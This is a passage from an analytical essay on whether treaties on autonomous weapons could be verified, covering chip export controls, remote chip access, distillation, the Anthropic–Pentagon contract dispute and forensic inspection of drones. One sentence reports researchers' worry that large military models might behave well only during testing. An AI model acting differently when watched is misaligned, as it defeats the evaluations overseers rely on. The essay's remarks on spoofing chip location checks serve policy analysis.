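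Chips rarely reach their theoretical peak, so the drone might need one that scores 70. A recent high-end phone scores a few hundred. The reasoning of Goodman and colleagues implies that no limit would work for this task, because a limit low enough to prevent it would also cover phones, cars and security cameras.

The current limit restricts a company that wants thousands of H100s to build a large model, but not an army that wants 10,000 Orins for drones. It could matter more for a large autonomous aircraft that runs several models at once and plans its own route, since the Thor module is close to the 4,800 threshold. Even then, makers of robot modules have some leeway, because the rules distinguish between chips for data centres and chips for consumers. Exporters who use one of the licence exceptions must give the Bureau of Industry and Security a data sheet showing which of these markets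 the chip is designed or marketed for. The distinction is reasonable if the aim is to limit the training of large models, but it puts the chips most useful inside a weapon in the less worrying category.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

The research company SemiAnalysis estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips to use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. Nobody has confirmed the estimate by counting the chips, but even 100,000 would be far too many for officials to trace one by one.

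Some diverted chips pass through South-East Asia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked for records of a Singapore investigation involving Nvidia chips and the company Megaspeed. They wanted to know whether American officials had mishandled the case.

A Chinese company can also use a restricted chip without importing it. The speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The customer sends its data and instructions over the internet to a data centre abroad, where the chips train the model, and the model comes back as a file. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the Commerce Department clearer authority over such arrangements,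 as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains.

The Commerce Department's own rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know the centre will supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the computing is for companies whose parent is based there. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion, but exempts American companies.

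"Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several of them. Data centres that already supply more than the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

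The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. A recommendation system can run on the same chips as a military model, so the operator has to know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is. The exemption in effect adds a test of purpose to a control based on speed. The operator can read the contract and ask questions, but a customer can lie about the work, as Toshiba Machine did about its propeller machines.

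SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, and expects Chinese developers to move training to China while running finished models abroad. The figure suggests that Chinese companies still wanted a lot of foreign computing, which they probably would not have paid for if Chinese chips had been as good and as plentiful. The controls have probably made their work slower and more expensive. But Chinese companies have kept producing strong models since 2022, using chips bought before each restriction, chips designed to fall just below the performance limits, and smuggled or rented chips. Nobody can say with confidence how much better those models would have been without the controls.

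### Checking where a chip is

Several proposals would have the chip help enforce the controls, much as relocation detectors do on machine tools. The usual design uses a signal's travel time to limit how far away the chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal cannot have travelled more than 1,000 kilometres each way, so the chip is not in China. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the answer arrive faster than the cable allows.

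In May 2025, members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have some form of location check before export. The White House's AI plan that July recommended exploring the idea. Nvidia later built location software that customers can choose to install. The November 2026 rule instead requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

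The Chinese government is suspicious of such features. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a hidden way to track it or shut it down, and Nvidia said the chip did not. A treaty partner would raise the same objection unless both sides could examine the device and both were subject to it.

A location check also has technical gaps. If someone extracts a chip's secret key, an ordinary computer in Singapore can answer the check in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A chip that stops answering may be stolen, broken or switched off. And a chip can be where its owner declared it while a customer in another country uses it remotely. The check would hardly work for weapons, because an army would not let the processors in its drones report their positions to a foreign server.

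### Could monitoring computers verify an AI treaty?

Building an AI model, called training, can take a very large amount of computing, while running the finished model, called inference, takes much less each time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines whether states could verify rules on the largest training runs by monitoring the chips used for them.

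He draws on a technical proposal by Yonadav Shavit, in which each advanced chip would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, including the data and the intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would visit data centres, choose some chips and read the fingerprints stored on them. They could then repeat small parts of the training to check that the developer's record produces the same fingerprints. If the fingerprints match, the inspectors know what the chips were doing. The developer could do the repeated calculations on secure equipment so that the inspectors never take the model away.

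Baker thinks that if states prepare, such a system would face problems no worse than those negotiators managed in nuclear arms control. There is precedent for disclosing data centres, since nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones or less. But engineers still have to develop chip checks that protect secrets and resist tampering, and states would need to start with a limited system and strengthen it later. He also warns that it must not be possible to evade the rules by using ordinary chips.

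In one of his examples, states might agree that any large model used in an autonomous weapon must be trained to be less likely to misbehave when an enemy tries to confuse it. Inspectors could check this from the record of a large training run. The method would suit a big model that plans attacks for a group of drones, and it might also cover a large model that an army uses to teach smaller ones.

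A monitoring system designed to find large AI training runs would have no reason to notice an army training a small model for a drone. Suppose the army trains the model on 100,000 pictures, goes through them 300 times, and needs 100 billion operations for each picture on each pass. The total is 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one H100 chip running at 300 trillion operations a second would finish in under three hours. A few gaming computers could do it in a day or two. A large training run of 10²⁶ operations is about 33 million times bigger and would keep more than 10,000 H100s busy for a year.

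Lowering the reporting threshold would not solve the problem. At 10¹⁸ operations, inspectors would have to monitor universities, hospitals, car makers and hobbyists, who train image models of the same size every day. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failure, but that earlier systems that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret sites. A secret programme to train a tank recogniser would be even easier to miss, since it needs only pictures of tanks and an office.

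Once the model is trained, each drone runs its own copy on its own processor, without needing a connection to a data centre. Inspectors could count those processors in a depot, but remotely piloted drones may carry the same ones to steady cameras or compress video.

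## AI models: licences, open weights and supplier refusals

The software that recognises a tank in a drone's camera image is a small AI model trained for that one job. It runs on the weapon itself, often alongside other small models that track a moving target or work out the drone's position from the landscape when satellite navigation fails. A recognition model might have 25 million weights, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they take up 25 megabytes, about as much as six phone photos. Researchers have published many models of this kind for civilian jobs such as counting cars, and an army can retrain one on pictures of tanks.

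Large general models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, do different military work. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, was supplying it to the US armed forces when the Pentagon ordered its removal in March 2026. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, had listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Holding it in memory takes at least 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so it runs in a data centre and not on a small drone.

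General models can still help an army build autonomous weapons. They can write a drone's software, label the pictures that train its image-recognition system, or search intelligence for targets. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) think policymakers have neglected this last use because they worry more about AI helping someone make chemical or nuclear weapons. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Alan Hickey of OpenAI (2024) applied Vaynman and Volpe's two properties to general models. Hickey found that the models are widely integrated and that their military uses are usually hard to distinguish from civilian ones, since a model that answers customers' questions can also analyse intelligence.

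The two kinds of model are also converging. A general model with seven billion weights needs about seven gigabytes, so it fits in the memory of a robot module. But most attempts to control AI models have concerned the largest ones.

### Export controls on weights

The American chip rule of January 2025 also required a licence to export some model weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model.

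The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 and instead issued guidance on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of American chips. The new rules of November 2026 did not restore the licence requirement for weights.

The control on weights would have done little to limit autonomous weapons even if it had survived, because training a tank recogniser takes tens of millions of times less computing than the threshold. Khlaaf and colleagues similarly object that thresholds and limits on publishing weights miss the narrow models that armies build for a particular task. They also argue that attackers can extract a closed model's parameters by sending it questions. This probably overstates the danger to the weights, since researchers who tried it on commercial models in 2024 recovered only one layer, though imitating a model's answers is much easier.

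An export control also does not stop the supplier's own government from using a model at home. It could delay a foreign state that wanted the best closed model for planning or intelligence, but only until someone publishes an equivalent.

### How quickly open models catch up

Sebastian Raschka estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Moonshot is a Chinese company, so an American control on weights would not cover the model.

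Other estimates of the gap vary with the tests used. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one score, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses scores from Artificial Analysis, as Raschka does, and shows the gap falling from nearly ten months around December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. A comparison on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for unfamiliar work.

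None of these tests measures how well a model plans an air campaign. But even ten months is short compared with the years an army takes to develop and buy a major weapon. The exemption in the January 2025 rule would also have ended a new closed model's protection once an open model overtook it, which would take months at the recent pace.

One reason for the small gap is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. At $30 per million words, a million 1,000-word answers would cost $30,000. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights, so a control on exporting them does not apply. The supplier can ban distillation in its terms and close accounts that send suspiciously many questions, but a determined customer can spread the questions over many accounts.

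On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026). It is indeed standard. Developers everywhere use it, often on their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official had a policy to defend and the other two may have been protecting friends, so it remains unclear how much distillation contributed.

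Distillation can also transfer ability from a large model in a data centre to a small one on a drone. An army could have a large vision model mark the tanks in 100,000 photographs, then train a small recogniser on the results. This would avoid much of the hand labelling that once made civilian software expensive to adapt. The army would still need photographs of the right tanks in the right conditions.

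### Llama's military clause

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under a licence. The licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not see what people did with their copies.

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a tool they had built by further training an early version of Meta's Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. ChatBIT answered questions on military subjects and was meant to help with intelligence and operational decisions. When the press reported the paper that November, Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it could not withdraw the copy the researchers had used.

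The licence did not stop military researchers from using Llama, but the case gives little indication of how much Llama helped China's armed forces. ChatBIT was a chatbot, not a system for guiding weapons, and 100,000 records is a small amount of training data. There is no public evidence that the Chinese army put ChatBIT into service.

Within days of the reports, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. It later extended this permission to allied governments. The old clause had probably mattered to these users, since a contractor such as Lockheed Martin has lawyers and can be sued in an American court. At least until the supplier changes the terms, a licence therefore restrains the supplier's own government more than a foreign army, and it probably restrains an armed group least.

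### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier that keeps its weights private can refuse a customer outright. The most public test of such a refusal arose from a contract with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Since March 2025, the Pentagon had used a version of Claude made for national security work. The terms permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

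In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

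Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that today's best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. He also said the two threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

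The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal designations followed in March under two laws. The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, a day after the first designation, when the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that they were "very close here".

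The same negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, had written the main justification. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

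The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivery. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was "a purely contractual limit". So if an officer had used Claude to direct autonomous weapons, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a contractor or news reports.

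### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says its models will not direct autonomous weapons. The contract, however, permits all lawful purposes and rules out independently directing such weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgment but does not ban the weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it.

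OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. The Pentagon can reach it only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety software, and some OpenAI engineers have security clearances to work with the government. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which the contract does not provide. A drone that has to keep attacking after the enemy jams its radio would need this, but a model in a data centre could choose targets before launch, or send new ones to a drone that still has a connection. In an internal memo reported by the press, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, and outsiders cannot inspect the software to decide who is right.

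### The two court rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. She also held that the first law covered sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier openly insisting on its terms. Her ruling set aside the designation under that law and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

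The Washington court upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two to one. The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that this requires no bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not use old versions indefinitely. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that the law was aimed at deception, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being labelled a threat.

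Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that an army cannot base its plans on an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. That is a reasonable ground for switching suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but a weaker one for punishing the existing supplier.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands.

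### What a refusal can prevent

OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within a day of Anthropic's refusal, so the Pentagon still had an AI supplier. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised such concerns. Similarly, Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after staff objected, and other companies took over the work.

A refusal can still make a government pay more, wait longer or accept a model it likes less. Hegseth had called Claude's capabilities "exquisite". But there is no public sign that the dispute delayed an autonomous weapon, and there is little reason to expect a delay, because drones can recognise targets without Claude. The dispute may do more to discourage other suppliers from refusing. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and a smaller company would struggle to take that risk.

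Suppliers have more freedom to refuse foreign customers. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Those firms can use Chinese models that are a few months behind. An armed group that loses its account can download one of these models, although it would need expensive hardware to run the largest.

### Records a treaty body could use

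Export licence records would show a treaty body who had lawfully received a model's weights, but not who had copied them. Llama's licence produced no records of use. ChatBIT became known because its makers published a paper, which researchers on a secret weapons programme would not do.

The Anthropic case put more on the public record than either of the other controls. The government had to file its reasons, and Anthropic described under oath how the Pentagon received and tested its models. Such disclosures could help negotiators understand what a supplier can see. But they happened to result from American law, and a state whose courts obey the government would produce none.

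OpenAI's cloud is the most promising source of evidence, because prompts pass through software that the company controls. In principle, OpenAI could certify to a treaty body that nobody had used its model to direct weapons. But while OpenAI says it could end the contract over a violation, it mentions no right to tell outsiders. Its engineers with security clearances could not reveal classified work without the government's permission. An army could also avoid leaving records with a supplier by running an open-weight model on its own servers.

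The Pentagon's version of Claude also recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores. A government could agree to show such scores to inspectors, much as a chemical plant shows its invoices. The inspectors would then have to establish that the log was complete. A missing tonne of chemical leaves a gap in a plant's stock, but running a model uses up only electricity and time, so deleting a prompt from the log leaves no such gap.

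Cloud records would still not cover a drone's recognition model, because an army can train the model and load it from a memory card without involving a supplier.

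## Telling an autonomous drone from a remotely piloted one

Without a supplier's records, inspectors would have to work out what a drone does from the drone itself. They might want to know whether it could attack without a pilot, whether it did so on a particular day, or whether its makers designed it to. These questions can have different answers, since an army may leave a drone's target-choosing software switched off for the whole war, and a frontline workshop may add such software to a drone whose makers never intended it to have any.

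The definition the Geneva expert group settled on classifies a drone only by what it could do, while compliance with a rule that a person must control each attack depends on what happened in that attack.

### What armies were using by late 2026

The best-documented kind of autonomy covers only the last stretch of a flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it until impact, even if the radio link fails. The drone is still a remotely piloted weapon because the pilot chose the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, says that armies had until then used machine vision on a large scale only for this kind of guidance, which they want because of jamming. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites an estimate that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because the enemy jams the signal or the target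 is out of radio range.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a September 2025 Wall Street Journal headline that AI-powered drone swarms had entered the battlefield. But drones can coordinate their routes and timing while a person picks the target, so a swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, weapons that identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target without human action had not appeared by the end of 2025.

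The best evidence of drones choosing targets comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, was flying towards a petrol station when it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Russian operators had chosen the petrol station, but software trained to recognise propane tanks chose the exact target, according to an account relayed in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

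Ukrainian investigators had several reasons for thinking the Molniya drones they examined were autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. About six had flown together on 6 July, and none sent radio signals. The wreckage contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which are computers for robots and run well below the speed limit set by American export rules. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that resellers offer them. The memory was not encrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images the drones used to navigate and the code listing what they would attack.

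This is good evidence that Russia has flown drones that can pick out an object and attack it without a pilot, but weaker evidence that the drone that killed the three people did so. The New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and the investigators all worked for or with one side in the war. Nobody has published a software log of the fatal drone's last seconds.

The case also depends on whether the target is taken to be the petrol station, which a person chose, or a propane tank, which the drone chose. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, calls these weapons "a battlefield reality" in Ukraine, but notes that states have not fully agreed on how to define them. Ukraine is itself testing systems that select targets in Crimea, according to its former defence minister. No deaths from those tests have been reported.

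A commercial AI processor is much weaker evidence of autonomy when investigators recover no readable code with it. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine announced that it had found the same kind of module in a Russian cruise missile, and said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI (*Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile*, 2026). Jackson searched the agency's public database in November and found nine Nvidia records among 6,377 components (*Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, 2026). They came from reconnaissance drones as well as several types of attack drone. The module lets a drone process images on board, which can help it navigate and follow a target as well as choose one.

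In the best-known case, a March 2021 UN report said that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020. According to Kallenborn's *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 this way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology. Nobody has publicly established whether the drone was operating autonomously or under remote control. Some later accounts leave out this uncertainty, including *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which calls it one of the first documented cases of weapons making targeting decisions without direct human control.

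The Turkish denial was about what the drone did in Libya rather than what Turkish drones could do. If a treaty banned possession of any drone capable of choosing targets, the dispute over Libya would hardly matter, because the agency's statement would be reason enough to inspect Turkey's drones. A case under a treaty that banned only the use of that capability would depend entirely on resolving the dispute.

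Similar doubts apply to two Russian attack drones, the KUB-BLA and the Lancet-3. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* reports that some analysts doubt the KUB-BLA has any autonomous ability. The claims that Russia used the Lancet-3 in Ukraine came from Rostec, a state-owned group that includes the drone's manufacturer and has a commercial reason to advertise it.

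### Inspecting a drone before anyone uses it

Suppose an inspector opens a drone in an army depot and finds a camera, a radio and a processor fast enough to recognise vehicles. A permitted, remotely piloted drone could have all of these, since the pilot needs the camera and radio, and the processor keeps the drone on target in the last stretch of flight. Kallenborn points out that the difference may be "just a setting" in the software.

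The inspector could ask to read the software, but Lamberth and Scharre observe that the army could change it after the visit, far more quickly than it could build another missile. They expect inspections to remain a weak option until someone solves this problem, and they discuss two technical remedies.

One proposal is to fit each weapon with a device that alerts inspectors whenever the weapon's software changes. An ordinary improvement installed just before a conflict could then look like a violation. The device would also have to go into every drone, including those an army expects to lose within days.

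The other option is to build the permitted software into hardware that nobody can rewrite. This would prevent a quick update, though inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody replaced the hardware. Armies would dislike it because they revise their drones' software as the enemy's jamming changes.

States could avoid the software problem by limiting something visible. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all armed small drones, however they choose targets. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because it would have been harder to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. But a ban on all armed small drones would also require armies to give up their piloted ones, which they use most.

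None of these difficulties comes from civilian technology. Guns that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells have no civilian version, yet some can either fire automatically or wait for an operator's approval.

Commercial parts can make an inspector's work easier. Kallenborn notes that investigators often have reference copies of a commercial drone's software and know its components, but lack both the copies and that knowledge for a military drone. After the Zaporizhzhia attack, Nvidia could confirm from photographs that the module was its own, whereas the maker of a secret military processor would have had no reason to help.

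### How inspectors told two missiles apart

Inspectors have solved a similar problem before. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which looked much like it. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes their first stages as identical. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, says only that they were physically similar. The missiles' sealed canisters were also close in size and weight.

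The Soviet Union assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the plant and watched its gates day and night, but could not go in. They could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold an SS-20, and scan it to measure the missile inside. The second stage was 2.87 metres long in the banned SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in the legal SS-25. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also have a canister opened and look inside.

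Even this simple measurement caused a dispute. In March 1990 Soviet officials sent missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans X-ray them, because the two sides had not agreed on how to operate the scanner. The US secretary of state protested, and experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk working out new procedures. The scanner was in use by the end of the month, according to FAS.

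The United States also worried that SS-20s might be hidden in SS-25 canisters at missile bases. An SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 carried one. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, some of which pass through the canister, so three warheads produce a different pattern from one. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains how the inspectors used this:

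1. In the summer of 1989 they measured both types of missile at Soviet bases, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. These became the benchmarks.
2. On later visits they measured each canister from outside while Soviet officials watched and recorded the same data.
3. A missile passed if its readings differed from the benchmark by no more than 50%. Otherwise the Soviet side had to open the canister.
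4. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings were.

Suppose one warhead gave a reading of 100 and three gave 300. Any missile with a reading between 50 and 150 would pass. The gap between one warhead and three was so wide that a fairly crude detector could distinguish them, and crude readings revealed little about the warhead's design.

Inspectors under two later treaties used the same kind of detector to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*. Russian specialists examined a newer model for 30 days before it went into use.

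The measurement worked because the neutrons came from the warheads. A Soviet crew could not stop the emissions during an inspection, and putting three warheads back on a missile would have taken time and equipment.

### Whether a trained model has a signature

The Help Net Security article reports on the 2026 paper by Fujimoto and Benz. They had the INF detector in mind when they wrote that AI has no comparable measurement. They mainly worry that large models advising commanders might escalate a crisis or behave well only during testing.

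A small drone that draws a box around a tank to help its pilot can use exactly the same model file as an autonomous drone that finds the tank itself. The difference is in the program around the model, which either waits for a person's decision or goes ahead without one. Even if researchers learned to explain everything inside a neural network, they could not tell these two drones apart by examining the model alone.

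Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the drone's entire software and compare it with the fingerprint of an approved version, much as earlier inspectors compared neutron readings with a benchmark. But the fingerprint would not show what the software does, so someone would first have to examine the approved version. A harmless update would also change the fingerprint completely, so inspectors could not allow a 50% margin as they did for neutron readings. And a match would apply only to the copy the inspectors saw.

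Other copies would be hard to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, while AI chips emit nothing similar and model weights can be copied without physical limit. It adds that unauthorised copying of the largest models may be somewhat easier to notice because of their size, but a tank recogniser the size of a few phone photos is too small for that to help.

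Running a model leaves a physical trace because the processor draws electricity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, to check whether the chip is doing the work its operator declared. Someone could perhaps try this on a drone's processor, but at best the current would probably show that the processor was recognising objects, which a remotely piloted drone's processor also does when the drone tracks a target.

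Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring how much computing power armed forces use for AI. They hypothesise that computing power is more closely tied to risk in military systems than in AI generally, and propose research to test this. The hypothesis may hold for large planning systems, but it looks doubtful for drones, since one data-centre chip could train a simple tank recogniser in a few hours.

The processor may be the closest thing a drone has to the neutron count used in nuclear inspections. A treaty could ban small armed drones from carrying any processor fast enough to recognise targets, and inspectors could open drones at random to check. Kallenborn considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone cannot act autonomously. That may overstate the case, because an ordinary phone processor is fast enough for simple recognition, so inspectors would have to rule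 those out too. The larger obstacle is that armies would have to give up the software that keeps a drone on its target when its signal is jammed, and few would agree to that while jamming stops so many of their attacks.

### Examining a drone after an attack

Kallenborn proposes putting more effort into examining weapons during and after combat. Armies lose drones in huge numbers, so investigators have plenty of wreckage to collect. The table shows what they might find and how it could mislead them.

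| Evidence | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No radio receiver | Nobody could steer the drone by radio | It flew to fixed coordinates, or its pilot controlled it through an optical fibre |
| No processor fast enough to recognise objects | The drone could not choose a target from its camera images | The explosion destroyed the processor |
| Stored code, logs and video | What the drone could attack, and possibly what it did | Someone erased, altered or planted the data |
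| Hundreds of drones changing course together as events unfold | There were too many for pilots to control one by one | Software coordinated the flight, but people chose the targets |
| Reactions faster than a person's | Software made the decision | Only the steering was automatic |

Most of these clues are weak on their own. A drone without a receiver may be a simple flying bomb with a programmed destination, and a large group of drones may just be following preset routes by satellite navigation. Arms control negotiators have shown little concern about either.

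The clues are stronger together. The Molniya drones had no antenna, which suggests that nobody could send them a target by radio, and the camera and the code for recognising propane tanks make a fixed destination unlikely. The code is good evidence of what the drones could do and fairly good evidence of what their makers intended, since training a weapon to recognise propane tanks is a deliberate choice. To establish what a particular drone did, investigators would still need its log, or enough of the wreckage to rule out a pilot.

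Investigators got much of this evidence by luck. Several of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and their memory was unencrypted, perhaps because they were experimental. The press has since described what investigators found in that memory, which gives Russia a good reason to encrypt the next version. Some military drones may also be able to destroy themselves to keep their contents from an enemy.

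Investigators also have to consider deception. An army could fit an autonomous drone with a dummy radio so that the wreck looks remotely piloted. The side that recovers a drone could add a processor or alter a file. There is no sign that Ukraine did this, but it held the wreckage and was at war with the country it accused. An international body would want its own experts to collect the drones, or at least a record of everyone who had handled them.

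Evidence from outside the drone can help, particularly to show what its makers intended. Kallenborn mentions intercepted orders, military doctrine and training. Building a reliable weapon also takes test flights, which other states can watch for. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, two months before the fatal attack.

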